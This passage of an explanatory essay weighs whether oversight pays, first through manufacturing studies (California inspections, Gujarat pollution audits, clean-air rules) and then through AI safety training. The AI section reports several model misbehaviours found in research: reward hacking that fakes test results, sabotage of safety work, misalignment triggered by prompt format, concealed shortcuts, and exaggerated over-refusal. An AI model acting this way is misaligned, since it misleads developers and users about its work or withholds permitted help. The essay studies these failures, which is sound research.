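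These results fit the optimistic case, but companies choose whether to seek certification. Certification takes months of work, so a company that expects to close next year has little reason to start. Matching can adjust for differences recorded in the data, such as industry and size, but probably not for an owner's private view of the company's prospects.

The growth in sales is also hard to interpret. Adopters may have sold more because their parts had fewer defects, or because buyers who insist on a certificate moved their orders from uncertified rivals. In the second case, sales would have shifted between firms without the parts getting any better.

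Certification may eventually make companies less likely to discover new products, because standard procedures remove variation, and variation sometimes leads to such discoveries. In 2002 the management scholars Mary Benner and Michael Tushman tested this idea in the paint and photography industries, using 20 years of patents and certifications under ISO 9000, the family of standards that includes ISO 9001. Companies that went further with process management produced more innovations that built on what they already knew, and these made up a larger share of their innovations. Benner and Tushman concluded that incremental work crowds out exploration.

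The evidence is a correlation, and incremental work can take a larger share without exploration falling in absolute terms. But defect counts and a few years of sales would miss this shift toward incremental work. A paint maker in a stable market might be glad to accept less exploration in return for fewer defects, but making film with fewer flaws could not save a photography company that was about to face digital cameras.

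### Random safety inspections in California

The evidence on worker safety is much better, because from 1996 to 2006 California's safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, chose some of its inspections in dangerous industries at random. David Levine and Michael Toffel, who also wrote the ISO 9001 study, worked with Matthew Johnson to compare 409 inspected firms with 409 that Cal/OSHA could have picked but didn't. They paired each inspected firm with the one closest in number of employees from the same industry and part of the state. Levine (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, presented the results to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives.

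The lottery avoids a bias in most comparisons of this kind. Inspectors often visit a workplace because of a recent accident or safety complaint. Injury rates tend to fall after a spike whether or not an inspector comes, so a simple before-and-after comparison may credit inspectors with a drop that would have happened anyway.

Voluntary schemes can mislead in a similar way. Levine asked the subcommittee to imagine 100 firms with average injury rates all adopting a safety method that does nothing. Two years later, some will have fewer injuries by chance. If only those firms can join the scheme, its members will appear to have improved. The ISO 9001 results could have a milder form of this problem if struggling companies gave up before certification.

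Inspectors often find that a firm's injury log is incomplete and order the firm to keep a better one, so the number of recorded injuries can rise after an inspection that made the workplace safer. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled after regulators fined a few of them millions of dollars for bad record-keeping. The researchers therefore used workers' compensation claims (claims on the insurance that pays injured employees), because an inspection gives nobody a new reason to file one.

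Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others, and the cost of compensation claims fell by 26%. There was some evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the study covered. Levine suggests that inspections could have done this by leading firms to fix the problem behind a violation, learn something from the inspector, or pay more attention to safety afterwards. The comparison can't measure any extra care that firms took because an inspector might come, since that would affect both groups.

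Critics of the regulator had called it a job-killer, and the trial gives them little support. About 18 of the inspected firms had closed by 2006, compared with 23 of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The effects on the growth of firms were also too small to distinguish from zero:

| | Estimated effect of an inspection | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
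| Payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

These figures make a large loss of jobs very unlikely. The sales estimate is much less precise, and a firm would notice an 8% loss.

Levine told the subcommittee that the inspections save employers billions of dollars a year. Compensation claims cost the average firm in the study $25,253 a year, so a 26% cut saves $6,566 a year, or about $33,000 over five years. Accidents also have indirect costs, such as stopped work, damaged equipment and the training of a replacement, which Levine puts at $2 to $5 for every dollar of claims. Including these, he estimates that each inspection saves employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000.

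At least two-thirds of that saving depends on the figure for indirect costs, which comes from an insurer's survey. In that survey, 56% of executives put indirect costs between $2 and $5. The estimate would also shrink by almost two-thirds if claim costs had fallen only as much as the number of injuries, and it leaves out what the firms spent to become safer. The direct saving is about 0.3% of a typical firm's payroll, and a compliance cost several times larger could fall within the confidence intervals without being detected. We therefore can't tell from the trial whether the average firm ended up slightly richer or poorer.

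The gain to society is clearer, because employers don't bear most of the cost of an injury. Levine roughly estimates that injuries and illnesses at a firm like these cause about $183,000 a year in medical bills and lost wages, and that compensation claims come to about a seventh of that. He puts the total value of one inspection at around $230,000 over five years, compared with the $33,000 that employers and insurers save in claims.

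### Why unsafe firms in Oregon lasted longer

In *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival*, Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues (2020) studied more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon over 25 years. They found that, in general, organisations that provided a safe workplace had significantly lower odds of survival and did not last as long. We would expect the opposite if safe workplaces made firms stronger.

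Organisations with disabling injury claims survived up to 56% longer than those without, according to Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*. The study used these claims, in which an injured employee misses at least three days of work or may never fully recover, as its measure of danger. Most of the researchers had expected the opposite result. The pattern was strongest among larger and older companies. Among companies with more than 100 employees, claims were associated with better survival until they passed about $9 million in a quarter, which hardly any company would reach. Companies with fewer than 30 employees got little or no benefit, and high claims tended to harm the survival of young, small or fast-growing companies.

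Anthony Veltri, one of the researchers, explains the result in INFORMS's *New Research Suggests Safe Work Protocols Can Increase the Likelihood the Business* (2019). He says that productivity and accidents both increase as workloads rise and slack disappears, and that firms that don't keep their workers safe avoid the expense and produce more.

A less damning reading of Veltri's description is also possible, in which a full order book keeps a firm in business but also leads to more accidents because the firm is busy. The researchers tried to allow for this by controlling for growth, output per worker, staff turnover and industry, though they had only proxies for some of these. They also could not observe how injuries and survival are connected. The study therefore doesn't show that a company would survive longer if it cancelled its safety training. But if the market strongly and reliably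 rewarded safe employers, a sample this large should have contained some sign of it.

The Oregon and California results conflict less than they seem to. The firms in the California study had 34 employees on average, and in Oregon the advantage of being unsafe nearly disappeared at about that size. The California trial can't show what happens when an inspector makes a company with 500 employees safer, and the Oregon data give some reason to expect the company to resist.

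The two teams disagree about how long an inspection helps. INFORMS reports that inspections in Oregon improved safety only in the short term, while the improvement in California seemed to last five years. The Californian evidence deserves more weight on this point because inspections there were assigned by lottery.

### Who pays the auditor in Gujarat

Factory smoke and waste water mostly harm people who neither work for the factory nor buy from it. The Indian state of Gujarat tried to control this pollution with private audits. From 1996, each plant with high pollution potential had to hire an audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured the plant's emissions and reported to the state regulator. On paper, a plant that broke the limits could lose its electricity, an auditor who filed false reports could lose its licence, and no auditor could serve the same plant for more than three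 years in a row.

But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. When independent engineers measured the same chimneys and outlets soon afterwards, they found that 29% of audit readings falsely put a plant within the limit, often just within it. For particulates, a kind of air pollution that harms the lungs, auditors put 7% of plants over the limit when the true figure was 59%, according to a summary of the research by Duflo and colleagues.

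The economists and the regulator then assigned auditors by lottery to a random half of 473 plants and paid them a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors. The trial introduced the changes as a package, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have done much, because an auditor whom nobody checks can take the money and still misreport. But reported pollution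 rose sharply when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses mattered too.

Emissions from plants with honest auditors then fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the comparison plants, mostly through cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty comparison plants raise that estimate, and it drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the economists limit the influence of the highest readings.

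The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. When a plant's pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. So only owners who were likely to face a serious penalty feared an honest report, as the deterrence formula predicts.

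Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant, counting expenses for plants, auditors and the regulator, and produced benefits of $7,300. They call these numbers far from definitive, partly because they counted the cost of pollution equipment but not of running it. If the numbers are roughly right, the audits were well worth the money for Gujarat as a whole, but not for the owner of a dirty plant, who had to pay for equipment that benefited people downstream.

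That is also why the old system was so stable. A plant had no reason to hire an honest auditor, and an auditor known for leniency got more work. There was some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat, but this was not enough to keep the reports honest. The economists say that in every audit market they know of, the audited company hires the auditor directly.

### Clean-air rules and the Porter hypothesis

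Michael Porter, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued in 1991 that strict environmental rules could make firms more productive. Pollution is often wasted material or fuel, so a firm that has to pollute less will look harder at how it works and may find savings it had overlooked. Economists now call this idea, that well-designed regulation can pay for itself, the Porter hypothesis. Vice President Al Gore soon used a version of the argument in a television debate with Ross Perot, who had warned that free trade would send American jobs to Mexico, where environmental rules were weaker.

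Across 450 American manufacturing industries between 1958 and 1978, those under heavier safety and environmental regulation had much slower productivity growth. If regulation caused the entire difference, it accounts for about 30% of the decline in manufacturing productivity growth during the 1970s. That is a big assumption, because industries that pollute heavily also tend to use a lot of energy, and oil prices rose sharply in the same decade.

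Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012) make a finer comparison in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, using nearly 1.2 million yearly observations of plants. Under the Clean Air Act, a county goes on a list when its air exceeds the federal limit for a pollutant, and only the plants there that emit that pollutant face stricter rules. Counties went on and off the list between 1972 and 1993, so the economists could compare emitters with other plants in the same county, and with plants in the same industry elsewhere, as the rules changed.

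Emitters under the stricter rules produced 2.6% less from the same labour, capital and materials. The true loss was probably larger. Plants raised their prices to cover the cost, which made their output look higher because the data recorded only revenue. The worst-hit plants may also have closed and left the sample. After correcting for both, the economists put the loss at 4.8%, or about $21 billion a year in 2010 dollars, which was 8.8% of manufacturing profits.

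The model behind this estimate helps to show what Porter's argument requires. Let *m* be the share of a plant's labour, and *k* the share of its equipment, that goes into making the goods it sells. The rest goes into compliance, such as an officer who fills in environmental forms or a device that cleans the exhaust. Then

measured productivity = *A* × *m*^α × *k*^(1 − α)

where α is the weight of labour in production and *A* is how well the plant turns working labour and equipment into goods. If a rule diverts 4% of both to compliance, *m* and *k* fall to 0.96 and so does productivity. Porter's claim is that the rule will also raise *A*, because managers rethink how the plant works. To pay for itself, the rule in this example has to raise *A* by more than 4.2%. On average, the clean-air rules fell well short of what was needed.

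Plants that faced strict rules on carbon monoxide, especially oil refineries, were an exception and seemed to become more productive, possibly because carbon monoxide is partly burned fuel and a refinery that captures it can burn it for heat. Porter had this kind of saving in mind, but it depends on the pollutant's chemistry, so a manager can't count on it for other pollutants.

Defenders of the hypothesis can fairly object that Porter recommended a different kind of regulation. In those years, as Greenstone and colleagues explain, the rules generally specified which equipment a plant had to install. This left plants little opportunity to find a cheaper method. A limit on emissions that let plants choose the method might have done better. But defenders have to say in advance what a well-designed rule looks like. Otherwise, they could call any expensive rule badly designed, and no evidence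 could count against the hypothesis.

Economists have also asked why a profit-seeking firm would need a regulator to point out ways to save money. The Mumbai mill owners had overlooked some, but they learned about them from consultants who spent months in their plants. A manager learns much less about how to run a plant from an order to fit a particular filter.

Greenstone and colleagues counted only the cost to manufacturers. Cleaner air isn't counted in a steel mill's output, so a mill that makes the same steel with less smoke looks less productive even if its neighbours live longer. The 4.8% figure shows that the rules cost factories more than they saved them, but whether the rules were worth having depends mostly on how they affected the health of people outside the factories.

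### Different defects in the two steps of the claim

Manufacturing offers good evidence that oversight reduces defects and that fewer defects raise profits, but for different kinds of defect. Randomised studies found that outside checks reduced injuries in California and pollution in Gujarat. A randomised study in Mumbai found that fewer stains on cloth went with higher profits, but no inspector forced the owners to change. To show that oversight raises profits by reducing defects, we would need an outside check that reduces the kind of defect the firm itself pays for. ISO 9001 comes closest among these cases, but the companies that adopted it might have prospered anyway.

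Firms bear more of the cost of some harms than of others. A customer who gets a faulty part sends it back and may not order again. An injured worker costs the employer something in compensation and lost work, but according to the Californian figures, other people bear most of the medical bills and lost wages. Chimney smoke costs the factory owner nothing unless a regulator makes him pay for it. We should therefore expect manufacturers to gain most from checks on their products, roughly break even on worker safety checks, and usually lose money on pollution checks.

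A regulator can change that calculation with penalties, as Gujarat's did for its dirtiest plants. Once closure is a real threat, an owner saves money by cleaning up. But he saves money only because the state created the penalty, and only as long as the regulator gets honest measurements and acts on them. An owner who says such oversight is good for business may be right about his own plant, but he would have no reason to pay for it if the regulator went away.

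## Training models to follow intentions, admit uncertainty and stop cheating

Customers want a model that does what they meant, admits when it doesn't know something and finishes tasks without cheating. Training a model to do these things should therefore be the safety work most likely to earn back its cost, just as manufacturers gain most from preventing the defects that their customers notice.

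### How feedback changes a model

Developers first train a language model to predict text from a huge collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. The pretrained model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3 to write a short story in French about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more writing assignments instead of a story. Developers then train the model further to shape its behaviour, a stage called post-training. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

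Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to a sample of prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt. From these rankings the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer.
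3. The language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and a training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

A reward model gives each answer a score *r*. In the usual version,

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

If two answers have the same score, the predicted chance is 50%. If A leads by 2 points, it is 88%.

The third step can go wrong because the reward model only approximates human judgment. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this at Anthropic. They split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a language model against one of them while checking its answers with the other. The two reward models agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one that guided the training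 gave higher scores than the other, so the language model was partly learning to exploit its mistakes. Developers limit this by subtracting a penalty that grows as the model drifts from where it started:

training score = *r* − β × drift

where β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model back.

An AI model can also compare answers in place of the contractors, following principles written by the developer. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) explains that this saves human labour, and that developers also hoped it would fix the "evasion problem", in which models trained with ordinary RLHF give harmless but less helpful answers.

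### Early gains and losses

InstructGPT was much better than GPT-3 at the tasks OpenAI's customers asked for. Contractors preferred its answers 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

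But it did slightly worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax. They reduced it by mixing some of the original pretraining text into the third step, to preserve what the model had already learned. This raised the model's scores on every affected test, and it beat GPT-3 on one, but it still trailed on translation and two reading tests. A stronger drift penalty worked less well because it also limited the improvements the contractors wanted.

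The training runs for the largest InstructGPT model used less than 2% as much computing as GPT-3's pretraining. This safety work gave OpenAI's customers a far better product at a small extra cost, though the model scored slightly lower on a few tests.

Bai and colleagues trained models of seven sizes to be both helpful and harmless. The small ones lost ability on a wide range of tests. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved on questions asked without examples and did about as well as before when examples came first. The same training made models already specialised in code better at programming. The small models' results may be partly due to how the team collected its data, because the contractors had mostly judged answers written by 52-billion-parameter models. Still, the pattern matches the coding results of Anthropic's earlier experiment with invented conversations.

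Training for harmlessness caused more trouble than training for helpfulness. Early in the project, many of the models answered almost any sensitive question with the same exaggerated caution, and told users who expressed the slightest displeasure to seek therapy. Bai and colleagues traced this to their harmlessness data, which contractors produced by trying to provoke the model and then picking the more harmful of two answers. The model learned what to avoid but saw few examples of a good reply to a difficult request, and it could score well just by declining. The team partly fixed the problem by including more helpfulness prompts.

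### Rewarding good judgment directly

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) tests whether a small amount of training in good judgment improves a model more broadly. The researchers described fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and care about risks, and had a language model invent realistic conversations that put those traits under pressure. In one, a director wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots before important visitors arrive in 50 minutes. Changing the brightness means updating the robots' firmware, and most of them are in the middle of a job. A good answer limits any update to a few robots rather than updating the whole fleet for the sake of appearances, explains when to abort and states the remaining risk.

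The researchers trained one model with ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained a second from the same starting point with the same amount of computing, but replaced 5% of its training data with these conversations. This comparison is strict because any capability lost by removing ordinary training counts against the safety work.

The second model did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment, safety and health advice, by an average of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Of the differences that were statistically significant, 30 were improvements and 3 were losses. It did not pay for this with lower ability on the tests that the researchers ran:

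| Test | Ordinary training | With trait training | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.5 | 76.2 | +4.7 (2.2 to 7.1) |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 71.0 | +4.8 (−1.1 to 10.7) |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4 | 30.5 | +7.1 (4.8 to 9.4) |
| Instruction following | 16.4 | 17.6 | +1.2 (−3.5 to 5.9) |

The gains in science and software are too large to be explained by chance in the choice of questions. However, training runs with the same recipe can turn out differently, and comparing one model with another gives little indication of how much they vary. It's also unclear why conversations about honesty and caution would improve software engineering so much. Perhaps a model that takes more care over its work also makes fewer mistakes in code.

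Two other tests suggest that the model learned more than rules for particular topics. When the researchers used only health conversations for the 5%, the model still improved on 17 of 19 alignment tests unrelated to health. The model with the full set of traits was also harder to misuse. A prompt telling it to act as a bad medical adviser lowered its average health score from 0.455 to 0.336, while the ordinary model's score fell from 0.395 to 0.144. Both models improved about equally when the prompt told them to act as a good adviser.

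The clearest drawback was over-refusal. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that both models had answered, so refusals don't explain the overall improvement. But the benefit may be smaller in real use than the headline figure, since the average gain was 3.6 points on the 16 tests based on real users' conversations.

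### Showing a model good examples during pretraining

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, made their change much earlier in training. The internet contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model trained on them might expect an AI to behave that way. The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and gave one of them extra documents about AI systems that face a high-stakes choice and behave well. These made up about 1% of its training text.

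The researchers then gave the models thousands of situations, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor loyal to itself. Before post-training, the ordinary model picked the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained with the extra documents picked it 9% of the time. On questions from textbooks, for which the team had written no matching documents, the rates were 40% and 6%. After both models had the same post-training and were instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the rates were 34% and 9%. Removing text about AI from the training data helped less than adding good examples.

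The extra documents lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability from 49% to 45%. The researchers call this a minimal safety tax, but the losses were uneven. On PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical reasoning, the score fell from 66% to 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the team added the documents only in the last 1% of pretraining, the average fell by 2 points and most of the alignment benefit remained, though scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 6 points.

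The team did only one run for each version, so some of these differences may be chance. Choosing the good option on a multiple-choice question is also much easier than behaving well during a long task. On this evidence, alignment pretraining slightly reduces capability, whereas trait training seems to improve the product. The documents showed the model how an AI should behave but gave it no practice at users' tasks, while OpenAI rewarded its models for good judgment during those tasks in its training conversations. That may explain the difference, but the OpenAI models were also far more capable, and no experiment has compared the two methods on the same model.

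### When "I don't know" looks like a loss of ability

Honesty can count as a loss of capability or an improvement, depending on who is grading. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models invent facts partly because training and testing reward guessing.

Some errors begin in pretraining. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but a stranger's birthday doesn't. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if the text contains no errors. A model could avoid these errors by saying it doesn't know.

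Most tests discourage models from admitting uncertainty. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". If a model has a chance *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so it should always guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance.

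They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A guess then pays off when

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0

which simplifies to *p* > *t*. With *t* at 50%, a wrong answer costs one point. With *t* at 75%, it costs three.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a shorter article about the same research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer 52%. The newer model's accuracy was 2 points lower, but it gave 49 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions.

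We can rescore both models for different costs of a wrong answer, measured in right answers:

| Cost of a wrong answer | Careful model, per 100 questions | Guessing model, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 9 | −13.5 |
| 1 | −4 | −51 |
| 3 | −56 | −201 |

The careful model is more useful than the guessing model when a wrong answer does more than about 4% as much harm as a right answer does good. For example, if a right answer saves a researcher ten minutes and a wrong one wastes five, the careful model saves her 90 minutes per hundred questions, while the guessing model wastes 135. If wrong answers waste enough time, both models do more harm than good, and she would be better off with one that declined every question. The careful model is still wrong on more than half of the questions it tries to answer.

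These are two different models, and neither was told about the penalties, so the comparison doesn't measure how much capability a model loses when it is trained to abstain. It does show that a developer can make a model more useful and still see it drop in the rankings. Part of the alignment tax on honesty therefore comes from the scoring, and organisations that run benchmarks could remove that part by changing the rules. Customers harmed by wrong answers have a reason to prefer the more careful model despite its lower ranking, but only if they notice the errors.

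### Lost calibration and variety

To abstain at the right times, a model needs an estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Researchers often measure calibration by grouping answers by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps. The result is the calibration error, which is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model.

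Post-training often damages calibration. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared seven openly available models before and after post-training on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning. Calibration got much worse for all seven, while accuracy rose for some and fell for others. The calibration error of Google's Gemma-3-12B rose from 0.02 to 0.53. On a science test, the average confidence of the Gemma models rose from around 40% to more than 90%, but their accuracy changed little.

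Their answers also became less varied, which is a drawback for someone who wants ten different ideas for a story. Bai and colleagues had already noticed that reinforcement learning narrows the range of a model's outputs.

Hu and colleagues recovered some of what the models had lost by averaging the model's parameters from before and after post-training:

new parameters = (1 − λ) × before + λ × after

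(Their main method averages along a curve, but a straight average gave similar results.) It needs no further training. Their results for Gemma-3-12B include a test of following precise instructions and one of avoiding toxic text:

| Weight on the post-trained model (λ) | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Calibration error | Following instructions | Hard mathematics | Avoiding toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
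| 0 (before post-training) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 16.3% | 43.2% |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.27 | 47.5% | 43.0% | 43.3% |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 55.1% | 58.2% |
| 1 (after post-training) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 55.8% | 86.4% |

The even mixture beats both original models on MMLU-Pro and halves the calibration error, but it is much worse at following instructions. A 90% mixture recovers about a fifth of the lost calibration and loses less than a point on instructions and mathematics, but its score for avoiding toxic text falls by 28 points. A developer who measured only capability and calibration would think this mixture had reduced the alignment tax with almost no drawbacks, and would miss that it had undone much of the safety training. Hu and colleagues warn that anyone who uses the method should test safety thoroughly first.

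We can't blame safety work for the whole loss of calibration, because post-training also taught these models to chat, follow instructions and solve problems. A company that wanted only a helpful assistant would probably see much of the same loss.

### Models that cheat on their tests

Developers often train coding models by rewarding them when their programs pass automatic tests. This works well as long as writing a good program is the easiest way to pass. But a model may learn to change the tests, or to write code that recognises them and returns the expected answers. Scoring well without doing what the task was meant to achieve is called reward hacking.

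In an example from Jagadeesh and colleagues, a user wants a better program for detecting abusive comments, but the supplied test checks only that the program reports a high score. The ordinary model suggested making the program report a fixed high score without training or testing anything. The model with trait training proposed building a working detector and calculating its real score.

A customer who took the ordinary model's advice would have a useless detector and a test result that hid the problem. He might find out only after abusive comments had got through, when the detector would be far more expensive to fix. In manufacturing terms, this is an external failure cost, and the customer has good reason to want the developer to prevent it.

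Reward hacking is also a safety problem because developers rely on tests to find out what their models do. A model that games the tests gives its developer bad information, much as auditors in Gujarat gave the regulator false pollution readings.

Learning to cheat can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which Jagadeesh and colleagues summarise, models read about ways to cheat and then practised on tasks where cheating was possible. At about the point in training when they learned to cheat reliably, they also started misbehaving in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work. A developer who dismisses cheating as a minor fault in a coding product may therefore end up with a model that is dangerous in other settings.

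Trait training reduced cheating even when the training conversations were only about health. On coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, the score for good behaviour rose from 0.136 to 0.400 out of 1. This is a large improvement, but the model still cheated a lot.

Another remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds a line to the training prompts saying that cheating is allowed. A model that cheats is then doing what the prompt permits, so it is less likely to learn that it is the kind of assistant that breaks rules. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this helped stop the misbehaviour from spreading, and Anthropic has used the method in training its production models. Developers can also mix good examples into the training data or train on them afterwards.

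All three remedies are easy to apply, since the developer only has to add a sentence or some ordinary training data. The larger drawback may be the misbehavior they leave in place. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested them on models that had learned from bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws. Each remedy made the models look safe on the usual questions, but they still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the bad training data. When 90% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were good conversations, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 25% of the time when the prompt also asked it to format its answer as a piece of Python code.

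Inoculation left a similar gap, because the added line could later set off the bad behaviour, as could a prompt of similar form with the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own answers or including its reasoning generally reduced the problem but did not remove it. Dubiński and colleagues trained on fixed examples, so the results may differ for the reinforcement learning that produces reward hacking in practice.

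The remedy takes developers little work to apply, but they have to test the model in many more contexts to find out whether it worked. If they punish a model for mentioning a shortcut in its written reasoning, it may learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it.

### Whether the gain comes from safety

Advocates of a negative alignment tax cite RLHF as their main example. Alignment researchers helped develop it, it made models less toxic, and every leading company adopted it because customers preferred the results. If more safety methods worked this way, companies would use them out of self-interest.

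Sceptics object that RLHF combines training that makes the model more helpful with training that makes it less harmful. If contractors had judged answers only on helpfulness, the model might have been just as capable, or more so, because it would never refuse. On this view, helpfulness training produces the commercial gain, harmlessness training still reduces capability, and the combined result hides that loss.

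InstructGPT supports the objection. Ouyang and colleagues did not train it to refuse harmful requests, and they called its tendency to follow them perhaps its greatest limitation. When prompted for toxic text, it produced more than GPT-3 did. Its popularity with customers therefore doesn't show that preventing misuse is good for business. Bai and colleagues' experiments also support part of the objection. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and one trained only on harmlessness did much worse than chance at judging helpfulness. But larger reward models handled both better, and the resulting assistants were very helpful and much less harmful, so the conflict between the two goals could be reduced.

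The OpenAI trait study is the best evidence against the objection. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. That model did not improve significantly on the ordinary model in any of ten alignment and health tests, while the trait-trained model improved significantly in seven. The comparison didn't cover science or coding, so we don't know whether the trait rewards or the conversations themselves caused the gains there.

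Part of the disagreement is over which safety traits also count as helpfulness. Truthfulness counts as both, because a user who asks about a drug wants a truthful answer. Openness to correction mostly benefits the people overseeing the model, and refusing to help a poisoner benefits the intended victim. The evidence that safety training improves the product is strong for traits the user wants and much weaker for traits that protect other people, especially since refusal training can weaken a model's reasoning.

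Safety training that improves a product may still add less value than spending the same money another way. Suppose a company can spend $10 million on safety training that adds $12 million to a product's value, or on ordinary training that adds $15 million. Safety training would earn it $2 million and ordinary training $5 million, and an economist would count the $3 million difference as a tax on choosing safety. Ouyang and colleagues showed that their training was the better choice at the time, because it improved the model more for its users than making it a hundred times larger did. Today's models already get such training, so the question now is whether more of it is worth the money. OpenAI's comparison, which used equal amounts of computing, comes closer to answering that.

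### Whether useful safety research speeds up AI

Safety research that makes models more useful may also speed up the arrival of dangerous AI, because better products attract customers and investors, whose money pays for more powerful models. Critics of RLHF think this happened, and that RLHF gave companies a profitable product without solving the harder problem of controlling systems more capable than people. They also think RLHF can hide danger, because contractors can mark down only the behaviour they recognise as bad. A model may therefore learn to look safe while its less visible faults remain.

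Ouyang and colleagues, including Paul Christiano, gave several reasons for doing the work. Companies are unlikely to adopt an alignment method that makes their models much worse, so a method that does little harm to performance removes a reason to release unaligned models. Working with real models also shows researchers which methods fail. And several proposals for aligning systems that surpass human ability use RLHF as a component, so researchers needed to learn how well it works. The team acknowledged that its approach did not directly address the problems that arise only with systems that surpass human ability.

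In a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano defended his part in developing RLHF. He argued that without RLHF, people would have underestimated what AI systems could do for longer, and that progress would have been slower at first but faster and more abrupt once they noticed. He also rejected the idea that any progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment.

His argument is plausible but depends on what people would have done with the extra time. If few of them would have worked on safety before AI's abilities became obvious, a delay would have achieved little. If safety researchers could have used those years well, the delay might have been worthwhile even if it led to an abrupt change later. The critics' point about hidden faults doesn't depend on timing, and the results on conditional misalignment give it some support, since models passed the usual tests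 after ordinary training but still misbehaved in other contexts.

Defenders of RLHF can also argue that other people would soon have invented it, because companies had such a strong reason to want it. This argument reduces both the blame and the credit its inventors deserve. If a rival would have found the method a year later, the inventors brought commercial progress and better-behaved models forward by about a year. Safety researchers make more difference when they work on methods that companies wouldn't develop for their own benefit. Such methods are less likely to speed up AI, but companies also have less reason to use them.

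## Why training a model to refuse can weaken its reasoning

Models often get worse at mathematics and science just after they are trained to refuse dangerous requests, such as for help building a weapon. This may hurt users who never make such requests, and who don't directly benefit from the refusals.

### How a thousand refusals affected three models

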